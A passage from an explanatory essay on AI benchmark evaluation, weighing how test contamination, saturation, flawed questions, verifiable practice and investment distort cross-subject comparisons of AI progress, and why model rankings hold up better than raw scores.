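Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* discusses results in tax, legal reasoning and corporate finance, but warns that AI is improving faster than the tests that measure it. Current evidence supports rapid progress in mathematics but cannot establish how far mathematics leads law, medicine or history.

### Other causes of uneven progress

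Exposure is only one reason scores rise faster in some subjects than in others. The other main reasons would affect scores on a matched fresh test differently from scores on a broader test of the same subject.

| Cause | Old public test | Matched fresh test | Broader test of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising exposure | Gain too large | Little or no extra gain | Little or no extra gain |
| Practice with checkable answers | Large gain | Similar gain | Gain if the skill carries over |
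| Saturation | Gain too small | Gain too small | True gain visible if the test is hard enough |
| Flawed questions | Scores limited or distorted | True gain visible if the new questions are sound | True gain visible if the questions are sound |
| More investment | Depends on how developers spend it | Depends on how developers spend it | Depends on how developers spend it |

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that the best predictor of how well AI does a task is now whether a computer can verify the result, as it can in mathematics and programming. The 2026 proofs fit this explanation, since no leaked answer could have produced them. They also make it hard to dismiss progress in mathematics as narrow preparation for a benchmark.

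Saturation has the opposite effect from exposure, because it hides progress. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, examined 158 benchmarks using the published results of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They calculated average scores that gave stronger models more weight:

| Benchmark | Weighted average score | Points left |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92% | 8 |
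| AIME 2025 | 89% | 11 |
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 17 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38% | 62 |

Saturated tests cannot show that progress in a subject has slowed. Someone who followed mathematics only through AIME 2025 would see progress almost stop in the same year that models began to prove famous conjectures. A subject with a newer, harder test would appear to overtake mathematics.

Flawed questions can also limit the score a model can reach. Epoch lists error rates of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. A model that solved every sound problem in Tiers 1–3 but got no credit for the flawed ones would score 57%. Epoch corrects for this by dividing by the highest possible score, so a raw 40% becomes about 70%. Without the correction, the rise in scores after the flawed questions were replaced would look like a sudden advance in capability. On SWE-bench Verified,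 flaws also increased the benefit of having memorized a solution.

The effect of investment is harder to separate from the other factors. Developers who care most about mathematics and code may hire experts, generate new problems and use more computing power in those subjects. That spending can build real skill, prepare models for a particular test, or both. METR adds that researchers may create benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make benchmark comparisons overrepresent fast-moving subjects.

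### Can we trust rankings even if the scores are wrong?

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." He says they succeeded despite their flaws because model rankings hold up better than the scores behind them.

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new version of ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by following the original procedure. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new version, but their ranking stayed much the same. Gains on the old test tended to come with even larger gains on the new one. Xiao and Cheng's comparison of language models on original and reworded questions supports the same conclusion.

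Differences in how much models have trained for a test can still change their ranking. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), which Hardt co-wrote, found that rankings on different benchmarks agreed much more closely after every model was given relevant training for each test.

Rankings also tend to agree across subjects, so a model that does well in mathematics usually does well in coding and reasoning too. Epoch AI looked at 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones. Epoch notes that some of this agreement is unsurprising, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

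These results make contamination less worrying for someone choosing between models. But even when leaderboards are correct and closely match each other, comparisons between subjects may be unfair.

Suppose that three successive models have true scores of 50%, 60% and 70% in both subjects. Exposure adds 1 point to every history score, but 1, 4 and 7 points to the mathematics scores. The observed scores are then 51, 61 and 71 in history, and 51, 64 and 77 in mathematics. Both tests rank the models correctly, and the rank correlation between the subjects is 1. But the observed gain is 26 points in mathematics and 20 in history, although the true gain is 20 points in both.

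A ranking of subjects can remain correct despite contamination if the true gap between them is larger than the difference in score inflation. That is probably the case for mathematics and self-driving, where exposure would have had to turn almost every wrong answer into a right one to create the gap. For mathematics and law, neither the true gap nor the difference in inflation is known, and a high correlation between the two leaderboards would not reveal either one.
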